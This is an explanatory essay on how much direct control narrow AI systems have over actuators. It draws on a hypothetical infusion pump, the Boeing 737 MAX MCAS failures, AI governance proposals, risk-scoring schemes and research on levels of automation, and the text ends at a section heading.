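# Actuator authority in narrow AI: advice, gated execution and direct control

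## Narrow AI systems and the three ways their outputs reach the world

A narrow AI system is built for a single task or a small family of tasks, such as reading X-rays, playing Go or predicting how a protein folds. Like most present-day AI, it learns the task from data instead of following instructions that a programmer wrote. "Narrow" describes the system's range, not its skill, and several narrow systems outperform every human at what they do. A narrow task can also be complex. The physicist Anthony Aguirre points out in *Keep the Future Human* (2025) that driving is nominally one task, but doing it reliably in traffic requires a good deal of knowledge about the world.

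Aguirre also distinguishes narrow from general AI by predictability. A strong chess program may play a move that no human would have foreseen, but its scope is predictable because it only plays chess. Someone who installs a narrow system can usually say in advance what kind of output it will produce, such as a move, a label or a number. The harm that output can cause depends on where it goes next.

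An output has to reach an actuator to change anything outside the computer. In engineering, an actuator is a part that moves something, like a valve or a brake. Here the word covers anything that turns an output into a change in the world, including an order sent to a stock exchange or a benefit payment. The output may first go to a reviewer, a person who can accept, change or refuse it. A system's actuator authority is how much its outputs can change directly, which depends on such things as the size and speed of the change and whether anyone can undo it.

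### One model, three arrangements

In a hypothetical case, a hospital patient is on a drip of a drug that raises blood pressure. Too little of the drug lets the pressure fall, and far too much raises it high enough to kill. Once a minute, a model uses the patient's blood pressure, pulse and weight to compute how fast the drug should flow. Its outputs are normally between 2 and 12 millilitres an hour. One night a sensor fails, and the model outputs 90 millilitres an hour.

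The first kind of output is advisory, meaning a prediction, score or recommendation that takes effect only if a person acts on it. For example, a system might display a recommended infusion rate on a screen, which a nurse reads and types into the pump. A nurse who knows the drug has a good chance to notice a mistake before entering the rate.

Now the hospital connects the model to the pump, but sets the pump to hold each new rate as an order until the nurse presses "confirm". This is gated execution, in which the system proposes an action that runs only after a person or another program approves it. A program could, for example, compare each order with a table of maximum doses and refuse the 90 without involving the nurse. A human reviewer's task also changes from entering a number to approving one.

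Finally, the hospital removes the confirmation step. The model's number goes to the pump every minute, and the pump runs at that rate. A nurse may still be in the room, watching a display with a stop button in reach, but the drug is already flowing at 90 by the time the nurse looks up. This is direct control even with the nurse there, because nobody approves each action before it happens.

The model and the fault are the same in all three cases. Only the steps between the model's output and the delivery of the drug differ. Withholding control from the system can block its good outputs as well as its bad ones. Under the advisory and gated arrangements, the pump stays at its old rate if the nurse is absent. This protects the patient from the mistaken rate of 90. But if the sensor is working, the pressure really is collapsing and the correct rate is 12, the patient stays on 4.

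The name of an arrangement doesn't settle how it works in practice. A hospital might let the model make small changes alone and ask for confirmation of large ones, which puts one system under two arrangements at once. A ward may also have gated execution on paper while a nurse at the end of a twelve-hour shift presses "confirm" forty times without reading. Finding out whether the gate ever stops anything requires observing how the ward uses it.

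### The worst case and the average

People who ask how dangerous the infusion model is may mean its expected harm or its worst-case harm. Expected harm is the sum of the harm each possible output would do, weighted by how likely that output is to occur and take effect. Worst-case harm is the greatest harm any possible output could cause, however unlikely that output is.

A device can have lower expected harm than another but a more severe worst case. In this example, a minor injury scores 1 and a death scores 1,000. The model in device A errs once in every 100 outputs, but the pump has a mechanical stop at 12 millilitres an hour, so an error causes at most a minor injury. Its expected harm is 0.01 per output. The model in device B errs once in a million outputs, but the pump has no stop, so an error causes a death. Its expected harm is 0.001 per output, a tenth of device A's, but its worst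 case is 1,000 times as severe.

For many purposes the average is the right thing to look at. A hospital that has to choose between the two devices, and trusts both error rates, should probably buy B. But the error rates are hard to trust because rare errors are hard to count. A model that goes badly wrong once in 5,000 outputs has roughly a one-in-seven chance of making no bad errors in a trial of 10,000 outputs. The trial also tests the model on different patients and sensors from those on the ward. A regulator who does not know the error rate can still read on the pump's label how much drug it can deliver in a minute.

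Errors may also occur together. If a manufacturer installs the same model at ten thousand beds and then ships a faulty update, it can harm patients at all of them on the same night, rather than causing independent accidents that average out over the years. An insurer can absorb frequent small losses far more easily than one large loss. Whoever decides what to permit is in much the same position, especially if compensation cannot repair the harm.

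The worst case alone is a poor basis for a rule, though. A nurse with no computer can type 90 or 900 into a pump, so a ban on every arrangement with a lethal worst case would also ban the drip. It is nearly always more useful to compare arrangements by how much worse or better the worst case becomes when a model gains or loses direct control. In the infusion example, a nurse who catches nine in ten bad numbers clearly cuts the expected harm of device B by a factor of ten, but the effect on the worst case is less clear because the tenth number still gets through.

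### Where the question arises in AI policy

Most proposals for governing advanced AI mainly target general-purpose systems and mention actuators almost in passing. One influential example comes from Aguirre, president of the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies. He wants governments to close the "gates" to AGI, which normally stands for artificial general intelligence but which he redefines as *autonomous* general intelligence. Aguirre argues that the gravest danger comes from combining three properties: autonomy (independence of action), generality (breadth of scope and the ability to take on new tasks) and intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks, considered strong when it matches a human expert's).

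*How to not build AGI*, a chapter of Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*, proposes hard caps on computation. No model could use more than 10²⁷ arithmetic operations in total to produce an output, including those used in training, or run at more than 10²⁰ operations per second. Governments would prohibit anything larger until an international agreement raised the caps. Below the caps, a developer whose system combined all three properties would need official approval of a safety plan before training. The developer would also be strictly liable, which means it would have to pay for harm whether or not anyone could prove fault. Aguirre expects, and hopes, that companies would then not build such systems until they could make them controllable.

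Systems that lack at least one of the properties are still permitted, and Aguirre calls them "Tool AI" so long as people can control them to a degree that matches their power. In *Engineering the future*, another chapter of Keep the Future Human, he counts systems with a single strong property as the least problematic. His examples include a bot that bids in auctions, which is autonomous but neither general nor very capable, and the Go program AlphaGo, which is very capable but narrow and easy to control. Systems with two strong properties have wider uses and, in his words, "higher risk", and he thinks managing them will take major efforts. He does not claim that tools are safe; his example of a tool is a chainsaw, which he contrasts with a pet tiger.

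He attaches two conditions to control. First, people should be centrally involved in what the system does and should not hand over important decisions to it. Second, to the extent that a system acts alone, it needs guarantees that limit its scope of action. By a guarantee he means a probability for some event and a reason to believe that number, which engineers in other safety-critical fields already provide. He hopes the strongest reasons will come from mathematical proof that a program has a given property, such as that a human can shut it down.

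Suppose the infusion model sets rates as well as a specialist physician but can do little else. While its answers stay on a screen, it is strong only in intelligence. Under the risk tiers in the *Appendixes* to Aguirre's Keep the Future Human, national authorities might then ask for a safety case (a documented argument that the system is safe enough), depending on the risk and the use. Connecting the model to the pump plausibly makes it strong in autonomy too, like the autonomous vehicles and trading bots on Aguirre's list, which would move it up a tier. In that tier, the developer must register the system before training it, and deployment requires independent audits and an approved safety case showing that the risk of major harm stays below an authorised level.

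Connecting an advisory system to an actuator by cable may not move it into a higher tier, because it may have belonged there from the start. Aguirre counts a system as strongly autonomous if it can take complex real-world actions without significant oversight *or can easily be made to*, and few modifications are easier than adding a cable. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety Standards Delivering Controllable and Beneficial AI Tools* (2025), published a month earlier with nearly the same tiers, lacks those last words, so there the cable does seem to change the tier. A regulator would therefore examine the model under Aguirre's wording, but the installation under the institute's.

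Under both wordings, the regulator counts a system's strong properties but ignores how much its actuators control. The infusion model could run a small syringe at one bed or, with the same skill and independence, set every pump in a national chain of hospitals. It would have two strong properties and fall in the same tier in both cases, though a single bad output could injure one patient in the first and thousands in the second. Aguirre's liability rules have a similar gap. They would leave self-driving cars under existing regulation, without the enhanced liability, because the cars are narrow systems. A narrow system that controls a dam's floodgates would presumably be exempt for the same reason.

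The omission matters more for narrow systems than for general ones. Much of the danger of a general system is that nobody can list what it might do. A narrow system's outputs can be listed, and the main remaining question is what they are connected to. That question still matters when the system is highly capable. Higher capability lowers expected harm by making errors rarer, but it doesn't reduce the damage a single error can do through the pump. It may even increase the worst-case harm, since people are more willing to connect a model to something big after it has performed well for a year.

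Taken literally, Aguirre's demand for guarantees makes the actuator relevant again. A guarantee for the infusion model might be that the flow will exceed 15 millilitres an hour less than once in a hundred million hours, because a mechanical stop prevents it and the model cannot move the stop. Engineers could defend that number without understanding the model. A hard limit is a bound like this one, which separate hardware or software enforces and the AI system cannot change. The Future of Life Institute asks for something similar when it proposes that developers of two-property systems quantify the risk of major harm, and it compares this with the studies of meltdown risk that nuclear operators submit in the United States. The regulator sets a threshold for unacceptable harm and caps the probability of reaching it, so the figure is neither an average nor a pure worst case.

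Aguirre makes one exception to counting properties. In a footnote to *Keep the Future Human*, he suggests that an expert virology system should probably go into a higher tier even if it is narrow and "passive", his word for a system that mostly provides information and leaves the acting to its user. A virology model has no actuator, but one of its readers may want to make a pathogen. The nurse in the infusion example protects the patient partly because the nurse wants the patient to live, so an advisory system isn't safe merely because a person has to act on its output.

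Calls for human control of AI have spread well beyond think tanks since 2025. More than 900 people and 313 organisations have signed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which asks for humans to choose whether and how to delegate decisions to AI, and to have the authority and capacity to override it. In September 2026, Finland and Norway led a group of 22 governments in declaring that humans must keep control of AI. The same week, Aguirre called for licensing in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (2026). Companies would have to guarantee that their systems are controllable and safe, before development and again before release.

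None of this settles which arrangement the hospital should choose. A nurse with a stop button can override the pump even under direct control, so a right to override is compatible with all three. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* is more definite about weapons of mass destruction, saying that nobody should design AI systems to control them. It makes no exception for systems that perform well, which is how people reason when they have the worst case in mind. There is no such agreement about pumps, brakes, trading orders or benefit payments, and someone has to decide how much authority to grant. How far does the worst harm that a narrow AI system can do depend on whether it advises, proposes or acts?

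## What actuator authority is and how to measure it

Control engineers use "authority" to mean how far a controller can move whatever it controls. An autopilot that can turn a control surface by ten degrees has more authority than one that can turn it by two, even if both run the same software. A human pilot also has authority in this sense, and has enough if moving the controls can still raise the nose. Actuator authority extends the idea to any actuator. No single number can measure it, because several quantities determine how much damage a wrong output can do before somebody stops it.

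### The components of authority

The size of a single action is the easiest component to see. In the infusion example, a pump that can run at 90 millilitres an hour gives the model more authority than one capped at 12. Rate is how quickly the effect builds up. At 90 millilitres an hour, the patient receives 1.5 millilitres a minute. If a nurse takes ten minutes to notice the change, the patient receives 15 millilitres, which would have taken nearly four hours at the old rate of 4 millilitres an hour.

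Repetition matters if the effects add up. If the hospital lets the model raise the flow by at most 2 millilitres an hour with each output, a model that issues a new output every minute can still raise it from 4 to 90 millilitres an hour in 43 minutes. Reach is the number of things one output changes, such as one bed or every bed in a chain of hospitals. Reversibility is whether anyone can undo the change afterwards. A clerk can correct a wrong database entry the next morning, but nobody can take a drug back out of a patient's blood.

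The last component is the cut-off, meaning who can stop the system, how soon, and whether stopping is safe. Switching off the pump ends the overdose, but it also cuts off a drug the patient may need to stay alive.

For a system that acts in steps, these quantities combine into a rough upper bound on the total change before someone intervenes:

n × s × (1 + T/τ)

Here s is the largest single step, τ is the shortest time between steps, T is the time until someone stops the system, and n is the number of things each step reaches. A limit on the running total can make the bound smaller. A 50-millilitre syringe, for example, cannot deliver more than 50 millilitres whatever the model outputs. An engineer can usually read s, τ and n from a specification, but T often depends on a person, so someone has to guess or test it.

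### Autonomy, capability and influence

Autonomy is acting without being asked, and it can vary independently of authority. A program that pays benefits only when a clerk starts it has little autonomy, but one click may send money to 100,000 accounts. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, score the two properties separately. They define autonomy as the capacity to act without external direction or control, and score it from A.0 to A.5 on a scale adapted from the levels of driving automation. They call the second property efficacy, define it as the ability to perceive and change an environment, and score it from E.0 to E.5. AlphaGo gets A.3 for autonomy but only E.1 for efficacy, because it can change only the state of a game. A Waymo self-driving car gets A.4 and E.4.

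AlphaGo also shows that capability, or skill at the task, can come with almost no authority. Low capability with high authority is more dangerous, and it doesn't require AI. For example, a crude program that compares one sensor reading with a threshold can have enough authority to crash an aircraft.

Influence is the effect a system has through people. An infusion model that only displays a number has no authority over the pump, but it may still determine every dose if nurses type in whatever it displays. An inspector can establish a system's authority from its wiring, code and specifications, but can establish its influence only from how people use it.

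### How MCAS gained authority

The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) is conventional software, without machine learning, in Boeing's 737 MAX airliner. *Summary of the FAA's Review of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), from the US aviation regulator, explains its purpose. The MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted higher and farther forward. When the aircraft approaches a stall, in which the wings lose lift, these engines make the control column feel lighter than regulations allow. To correct this, when a sensor shows a high angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air), MCAS turns the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, so that the nose tends to drop and the pilot has to pull harder.

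Boeing first limited MCAS to 0.6 degrees of stabilizer movement, at high speeds and in conditions that airline flights do not normally meet. Test pilots then found that the MAX also handled poorly near a stall at lower speeds. In March 2016, a year before certification, Boeing let MCAS activate at those speeds and raised the maximum movement to 2.5 degrees, just over four times the original limit. The fullest account of these changes is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which the committee's Democratic staff wrote after an 18-month investigation.

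Part of that increase is less alarming than it looks, because control surfaces have less effect at low speed. The FAA points out that a large movement at low speed does about as much as a small one at high speed. Degrees measure how far the surface moves, but the effect on the aircraft also depends on its speed. Still, 2.5 degrees was about half of the stabilizer's total travel, according to *MCAS Certification Flawed*, the aviation news site AVweb's summary of a *Seattle Times* investigation. The newspaper reported that engineers who worked on the safety assessment did not know about the increase.

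The original specification limited each MCAS command to 2.5 degrees but set no limit on the total. Each new command started from the stabilizer's current position, so repeated commands could move it to the end of its travel. Peter Lemme, a former Boeing flight-controls engineer quoted by AVweb, called this "unlimited authority". Pilots could move the stabilizer back with an electric trim switch, but doing so also reset MCAS. If the sensor still wrongly showed a high angle, MCAS issued another command five seconds after the pilot released the switch. A pilot who trimmed back one degree after each full command would end every cycle 1.5 degrees further nose-down.

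In June 2016 a Boeing test pilot found that MCAS kept cancelling the pilot's trim during a low-speed manoeuvre. One engineer then wrote that a pilot who fought the inputs could eventually end up with the stabilizer badly out of position, but did not think this was a safety issue. Boeing later told the FAA that its engineers and test pilots had considered repeated unintended activation during development and judged it "no worse than single unintended MCAS activation". After the first crash, Indonesian investigators tested that judgement in a simulator and found that the control column became too heavy to move after two activations that the pilot did not counter.

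MCAS also used data from only one angle-of-attack sensor per flight, although the MAX has two, one on each side of the nose. It switched sides between flights. In December 2015 a Boeing engineer asked in an email whether this left the aircraft vulnerable to the failure of one sensor. The House committee cites a CNN count of at least 216 reports since 2004 of angle-of-attack sensors that failed or needed repair, replacement or adjustment.

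### A hazard rating that depended on reaction time

Boeing accepted a single sensor because its engineers classed an unwanted MCAS activation as "hazardous", one category below "catastrophic", which the FAA uses for failures likely to kill several people. Their rating assumed a trained crew working together. They expected pilots to treat the activation as a runaway stabilizer, a fault that pilots train for, and to respond within four seconds. Under FAA guidance, the failure of a single component should never lead to a catastrophic outcome, so a higher rating would have ruled out the single sensor. Lemme doubts that even a hazardous failure should have depended on one.

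Boeing had evidence against the four-second assumption from the start. In November 2012 an engineer reported on simulator sessions in which the stabilizer ran away during a tightening turn. One pilot, helped by teamwork, reacted in about four seconds. Another took more than ten, could not keep the aircraft from going too fast, and found the result catastrophic. The engineer asked whether to assume that some pilots would be too slow and raise the rating, but Boeing kept the lower one. It repeated the ten-second result almost word for word in six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, and the House committee found no sign that anyone told the FAA.

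Two pilots in a simulator are enough to show that a slow response is possible, which is all a worst-case analysis needs, though they cannot establish how often a crew would be too slow. The evidence for the four-second figure was also weak. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of regulators from several countries, found no studies to support the FAA's guidance on how quickly pilots recognise and respond to a malfunction. The simulator sessions were also easier than a real failure, in which a bad angle-of-attack sensor sets off several other warnings at once. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that Boeing had never tested how this combination would affect a crew.

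On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 took off from Jakarta with a miscalibrated sensor. MCAS activated more than 20 times in about six minutes before the aircraft hit the sea. On 10 March 2019, MCAS activated four times before Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed near Addis Ababa. The crashes killed all 346 people on board. Maintenance errors and confusion in the cockpit contributed, so the stabilizer movement was not the only cause. Both crews had a switch that would have cut MCAS off from the stabilizer motor, but a cut-off reduces authority only if people use it in time.

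Boeing had already built a version of MCAS with less authority, for the US Air Force's KC-46 refuelling tanker. After the crashes, it redesigned the MAX version to be more like the tanker's. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2020) made the new software mandatory.

| | KC-46 tanker | 737 MAX as certified in 2017 | 737 MAX after the redesign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nose-down movement | Limited enough for pilots to counter more easily | Up to 2.5 degrees per activation, with no limit on the total | Stops while the pilot can still control pitch with the column alone |
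| Repetition | Once per activation | Again five seconds after each trim input | Once per high-angle event |
| Angle-of-attack sensors | At least two | One | Two, with a shut-off if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees |
| What the crew must do after a fault | Pull back on the stick | Recognise a runaway stabilizer and follow the procedure | Nothing that depends on a fast reaction |

The second sensor makes false activations less likely, and the other changes limit the harm a false activation can do. The new limit on movement is more useful than a fixed number of degrees because it depends on how much control the pilot has left. The FAA also required that safe flight after any foreseeable stabilizer failure no longer depend on how quickly the crew carries out an emergency procedure. In the formula above, this means Boeing had to make the bound hold however large T is.

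The shut-off works because the MAX can fly and land safely without MCAS. If the two sensors disagree for long enough, the software disables MCAS for the rest of the flight, and the pilot loses only the heavier control feel near a stall. The infusion pump can't be shut off as safely, because a patient may depend on the drug.

### The efficacy matrix

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel offer a way to compare very different systems by combining how much a system can change within its environment with how consequential that environment is. A simulated environment, such as a game, is contained, and people can often reset it. In a mediated environment, the system affects the real world only through people, who have to interpret its output, decide or act. In a physical environment, it affects tangible objects with no human in between.

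| Environment | Observation only | Constrained | Intermediate | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | E.0 | E.1 | E.2 | E.3 |
| Mediated | E.0 | E.2 | E.3 | E.4 |
| Physical | E.0 | E.3 | E.4 | E.5 |

Except for systems that only observe, each step right or down raises the score by one level. Putting a person between a system and the physical world therefore always lowers the score by one level, the same as cutting the system's power from intermediate to constrained. If the infusion model's effects count as constrained, it scores E.3 when it runs the pump and E.2 when a nurse has to enter the rate.

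Some discount is justified because people are slow. A nurse who types in each rate limits how often the model can act and how many beds it can reach. But the discount is always the same size, so it cannot reflect how much a particular person slows the system or how often that person says no. The definition of mediation requires only human action, so the model gets the same discount whether the nurse checks each rate against the patient's chart or presses "confirm" without looking. An official who approves 100,000 payments with one click also counts as a mediator, although the approval does nothing to limit reach.

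The three environments leave out some actuators as well. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel contrast a financial adviser that can only recommend trades with one that executes trades worth millions of dollars. The first clearly works in a mediated environment. The second fits none of the three, because it needs no human to act and an order on an exchange is neither a tangible object nor a simulation. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model that can operate other software, is also hard to place. They score it E.3 because it works mainly through people but can also affect the world more directly.

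MCAS is harder to place in the matrix. It belongs in the physical row, but its column is debatable. It could do only one thing, which suggests "constrained", but that one thing could put an airliner into an unrecoverable dive. The definitions also give no clear reason to put the 2.5-degree version in a different column from the 0.6-degree version, so the matrix is too coarse to reflect the change that mattered most. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel present the matrix as a heuristic for use before deployment and suggest adding speed, scale and reversibility, which are roughly the components that the MCAS case shows to be missing.

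### Empowerment as a measure of control

To put a number on how much a system can change, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest empowerment, a quantity that Klyubin and colleagues introduced in 2005. It measures how much an agent's actions can influence what its own sensors will register later. In information theory this is a channel capacity:

C = max I(A; S′)

A is the action, S′ is the later sensor reading, and I is their mutual information, which measures how much an observer learns about one from knowing the other. The maximum is taken over all the ways the agent could choose its actions. A controller with four settings that each reliably produce a different reading has an empowerment of 2 bits, because log₂ 4 = 2. If all four settings produce the same reading, its empowerment is zero.

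Kasirzadeh and Gabriel use a version of empowerment that runs from 0 to 1. Values below 0.33 count as constrained, values from 0.33 up to 0.67 as intermediate, and higher values as comprehensive. Empowerment is measurable in principle, but these cut-offs just divide the scale into thirds. They give no empowerment value for any of the four systems they profile, so the efficacy levels they assign are judgements too.

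Even a careful measurement of empowerment would be a poor guide to harm. A switch that turns a reading lamp on or off has one bit of empowerment, and so does a switch that opens or closes a dam's floodgate, provided a sensor can detect the difference. Empowerment also depends on the agent's sensors. If an angle-of-attack sensor jams at a high reading, nothing MCAS does will change that reading, so MCAS has zero empowerment through that sensor when it is most likely to crash the aircraft.

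### Criticality, access and permissions

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an AI's deployment environment using three factors. The report is concerned with general-purpose AI that people might lose control of, but the factors also apply to narrow systems. Criticality is the importance of the systems the AI interacts with, such as an energy grid. Access covers the resources and channels through which the AI can affect the world, including internet connections and links to other software. Permissions are its authorisations to take specific actions, such as running code or starting a financial transaction.

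Permissions come closest to actuator authority, but they describe kinds of action and leave out the amount. A program can have the same permission to start payments whether the bank limits each payment to 50 dollars or to 50 million. MCAS had permission to move the stabilizer in both of its early versions. The three factors work well as a checklist, but the report attaches no numbers to them.

*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) recommends starting with a similar trio of deployment context, affordances (roughly, what a system's surroundings enable it to do) and permissions. It argues that nobody can yet say with confidence which capabilities or tendencies would cause people to lose control of an AI system, but whoever deploys a system can already decide what to connect it to. This argument is at least as strong for narrow systems, which usually have few connections to list.

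### Two scoring schemes from 2026

Some recent proposals do assign numbers. Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026), in *Recursive Governance*, designed a risk score for banks that use agents built on language models. The score has three inputs. Impact, I, runs from 1 to 10 and is supposed to measure the greatest harm that a wrong output could do. A system that only retrieves information scores 1, one whose recommendations go to a human with the power to act on them scores 5, and one that can write directly to a trading system without human confirmation scores 10. Autonomy, A, runs from 1, where a person approves every action, to 5, where nobody reviews individual actions. The tool score, T, adds up weights for the tools a system has, from 0.5 for reading internal data to 5 for irreversible actions such as trades, with a ceiling of 20. The formula is

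R = 0.6 × I × A + 0.4 × T

and the maximum is 38. A score of 28.5 or more puts a system in Tier 1, the riskiest, and a score below 15.2 puts it in Tier 3.

A hypothetical model reads two external market feeds, with a weight of 1 each, and recommends trades to a person who approves every one. It scores 0.6 × 5 × 1 + 0.4 × 2 = 3.8, well inside Tier 3. If the bank lets the same model place the trades without review, impact rises from 5 to 10, autonomy from 1 to 5 and the tool score from 2 to 7, which gives 32.8 and puts the model in Tier 1. Of the 29 extra points, only 2 come from the new tool. The other 27 come from impact and autonomy, which both rise because nobody confirms the trades any more, so the formula counts the loss of human review twice and multiplies the two counts together.

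The impact values also fit poorly with their definition. If the person receiving the recommendation can place the same order as the machine, the greatest possible harm is the same in both cases, so the adviser should also score 10. Scoring it 5 assumes that advice is half as dangerous. But changing the value wouldn't change the tier. With A at 1, the highest possible score is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 20 = 14, so a system whose every action needs approval always falls in Tier 3, even if it proposes wire transfers of unlimited size.

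None of these inputs measures harm. A manager in the business that uses the system assigns the impact value, and the chief risk officer or a delegate countersigns it. Narayanan and Nagaraj chose the weights themselves and demonstrated the scheme on 17 simulated agents. The tool score starts from a count of the tools a system has, but it doesn't reflect how often or on what scale the system uses them.

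*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) proposes tiers for deciding who should have access to which AI systems. Its autonomy scale runs from systems that only answer prompts, through tools that need human confirmation and systems with delegated authority over external actions, to systems that can acquire resources or modify their own deployment. The scale therefore places acting above answering, although it does not directly compare write access with recommendations. Separate axes cover the consequences of the domain, capability, intended use and demonstrated safety. Ratings on all the axes are ordinal judgements, and a system's tier is the highest that any axis indicates.

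Taking the highest value gives a very different result from multiplying. Toh and Jain list financial market operations among their high-consequence domains and put any system meant for operational use there in the top tier. Requiring human approval does not lower the tier. The hypothetical trade adviser is therefore in Tier 3 under both schemes, but Tier 3 is the lowest level of risk for Narayanan and Nagaraj and the highest for Toh and Jain.

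## Levels of automation: what the scales say and what they leave out

Engineers were ranking machines by how much they leave to a person long before anyone scored AI agents. The best-known ranking comes from a 188-page study of remote-controlled submersibles, Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978). An operator on a ship can work a submersible's arm by hand or leave part of the job to a computer. Sheridan and Verplank listed ten ways of dividing the work, which usually appear today in roughly this form:

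| Level | What the computer does | What has to happen before the action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | The person decides and acts |
| 2 | Lists all the options | The person chooses and acts |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | The person chooses and acts |
| 4 | Recommends one option | The person decides whether to follow it |
| 5 | Recommends one option and carries it out on approval | The person consents |
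| 6 | Announces an action and carries it out after a delay | The person lets the veto period run out |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | Nothing |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request | Nothing |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if its own rules call for it | Nothing |
| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the person | Nothing |

Advice ends at level 4. Level 5 is gated execution, and levels 6 and above are direct control, because nobody has to approve the action. The nurse in the infusion example can refuse the rate of 90 at both level 5 and level 6. But if the nurse is out of the room, the pump stays at 4 millilitres an hour at level 5 and goes to 90 at level 6 when the veto period ends. Levels 7 to 10 differ mainly in what the person learns afterwards, which affects how soon anyone can step in.

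In the slightly different 1978 wording of level 1, the human does the whole job up to the point of handing it to the computer to carry out, so a computer may be moving the arm even at the bottom of the scale. From the start, the levels ranked who decides, so even when a person makes every decision, the machine carrying them out may be very powerful.

### Four functions instead of one ladder

A single scale is awkward for describing a system that fully automates one part of a job and leaves another part manual. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) splits the job into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and carrying it out. Designers can automate each function to a different degree, so the model gives a system a level for each function instead of one overall level.

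Suppose the hospital leaves the infusion model unconnected to the pump, but a ward protocol tells nurses to enter whatever rate appears on the screen. The profile is then high on selection and low on execution:

| Function | At the bedside | Degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | Sensors read pressure and pulse every minute | High |
| Analysing it | The model estimates how the patient is responding to the drug | High |
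| Selecting a decision | The model outputs one rate, which the protocol tells the nurse to use | High |
| Carrying it out | The nurse types the rate into the pump | Low |

Unlike a single level on the scale, this profile shows both that the model has no authority over the pump and that it determines almost every dose.

Parasuraman and his co-authors wanted designers to choose a profile by first asking how it would affect the people working with the system, and then how reliable the automation was and how serious its errors would be. They accepted automating the first two functions, provided the automation was reliable. For selection, they recommended high automation only where the risk was low. In air traffic control, for example, a computer could suggest a manoeuvre to keep two aircraft apart, but a controller should make the choice. If designers did automate a risky selection, Parasuraman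 and his colleagues wanted something close to gated execution, with a person keeping some part in carrying out the choice so that somebody would review it before it took effect.

In this advice, risk is a form of expected harm, the severity of an error multiplied by its probability. The designer has to supply the severity from outside the model, because neither the four functions nor their degrees include it.

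### What automation does to the person left in charge

Keeping a person involved helps only if that person can still do something useful. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, gave several reasons to doubt that they can. She was writing about conventional process control, in which computers run an industrial plant in normal conditions and a human operator takes over when something goes wrong.

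Operators lose manual skills that they don't use, so a formerly expert operator who has spent years watching a screen may set the process oscillating when they take over. They also lose track of what the plant is doing. Operators of manual plants sometimes came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, but an emergency leaves no time for that. Emergencies also tend to need unusual actions, so the operator who takes over should be more skilled than average.

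Watching for rare faults is hard. Bainbridge cites vigilance research in which even highly motivated people could not keep their visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where little happens. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. And if a plant has installed a computer because it makes better decisions than people do, Bainbridge says the operator monitoring it has "an impossible task", because they have no good way to tell which of its decisions to reject.

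She says just as bluntly that an operator who only carries out a computer's instructions is acting as a transducer, a part that converts one signal into another, and that the computer could drive a more reliable one. This describes the nurse under the ward protocol fairly well. It can be read as a case for connecting the model to the pump, or for giving the nurse a real decision to make.

Bainbridge's argument also suggests that raising the level of automation makes the worst case worse. In the rough bound on total change given earlier, it probably lengthens T, the time until someone stops the system, because the person takes longer to notice the fault and work out what to do. The size of each step, the interval between steps and the reach stay the same. For failures that develop within seconds, Bainbridge wanted a reliable automatic response. Where engineers could not provide one and the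 consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they should not build the process.

### The evidence from experiments

In 2014 Linda Onnasch and three colleagues pooled 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. They counted a system as more automated if it automated one of the four functions to a higher level, automated a later function, or both. Within each experiment they ranked the conditions by automation and by measured result, and computed Kendall's tau, a rank correlation that runs from −1 to +1. A positive value means the measured result rose with automation.

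| Measure | Experiments | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Manual performance after it broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness (knowing what is going on) | 11 | −0.29 |

With more automation, people did better at routine work but recovered worse when the automation failed. Onnasch and her co-authors call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall farther. They found no degree of automation below which routine work improved without recovery getting worse, which counts against the common advice to choose a medium level.

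The trade-off looked steepest where automation moved from analysing information to selecting an action. In the six experiments that spanned this boundary, tau was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. A plausible explanation is that people who choose actions themselves stay more aware of the situation. But the −0.90 has limited support because, judging by the results listed for each experiment, only two of the six can have contributed to it, and the same three researchers in Berlin ran both.

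If the effect is real, withholding control of the actuator may not be enough to keep people alert. A screen that explains why a patient's blood pressure is falling and one that recommends an infusion rate of 8 millilitres an hour are both advisory, but the first provides analysis while the second selects an action. The recommendation would reduce the nurse's readiness even if the system had no connection to the pump.

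In these experiments, the automation failed by stopping, and people had to do its job by hand. When the infusion model outputs 90, the automation keeps running but is wrong, so the −0.34 does not measure how often a nurse would catch the mistake.

Research on driving suggests that the effect depends on what people do with their free attention. *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* (2014), a review of earlier studies, found that drivers who took up other tasks had less situation awareness than in manual driving. This happened both with cruise control that keeps its distance from the car ahead and with highly automated driving, but only highly automated driving left drivers free to look away from the road. In *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, Vasta and Biondi (2025) describe later findings on partly automated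 cars as mixed, with some studies reporting an unsuitable mental workload and others about the same workload as in manual driving.

### The case against levels

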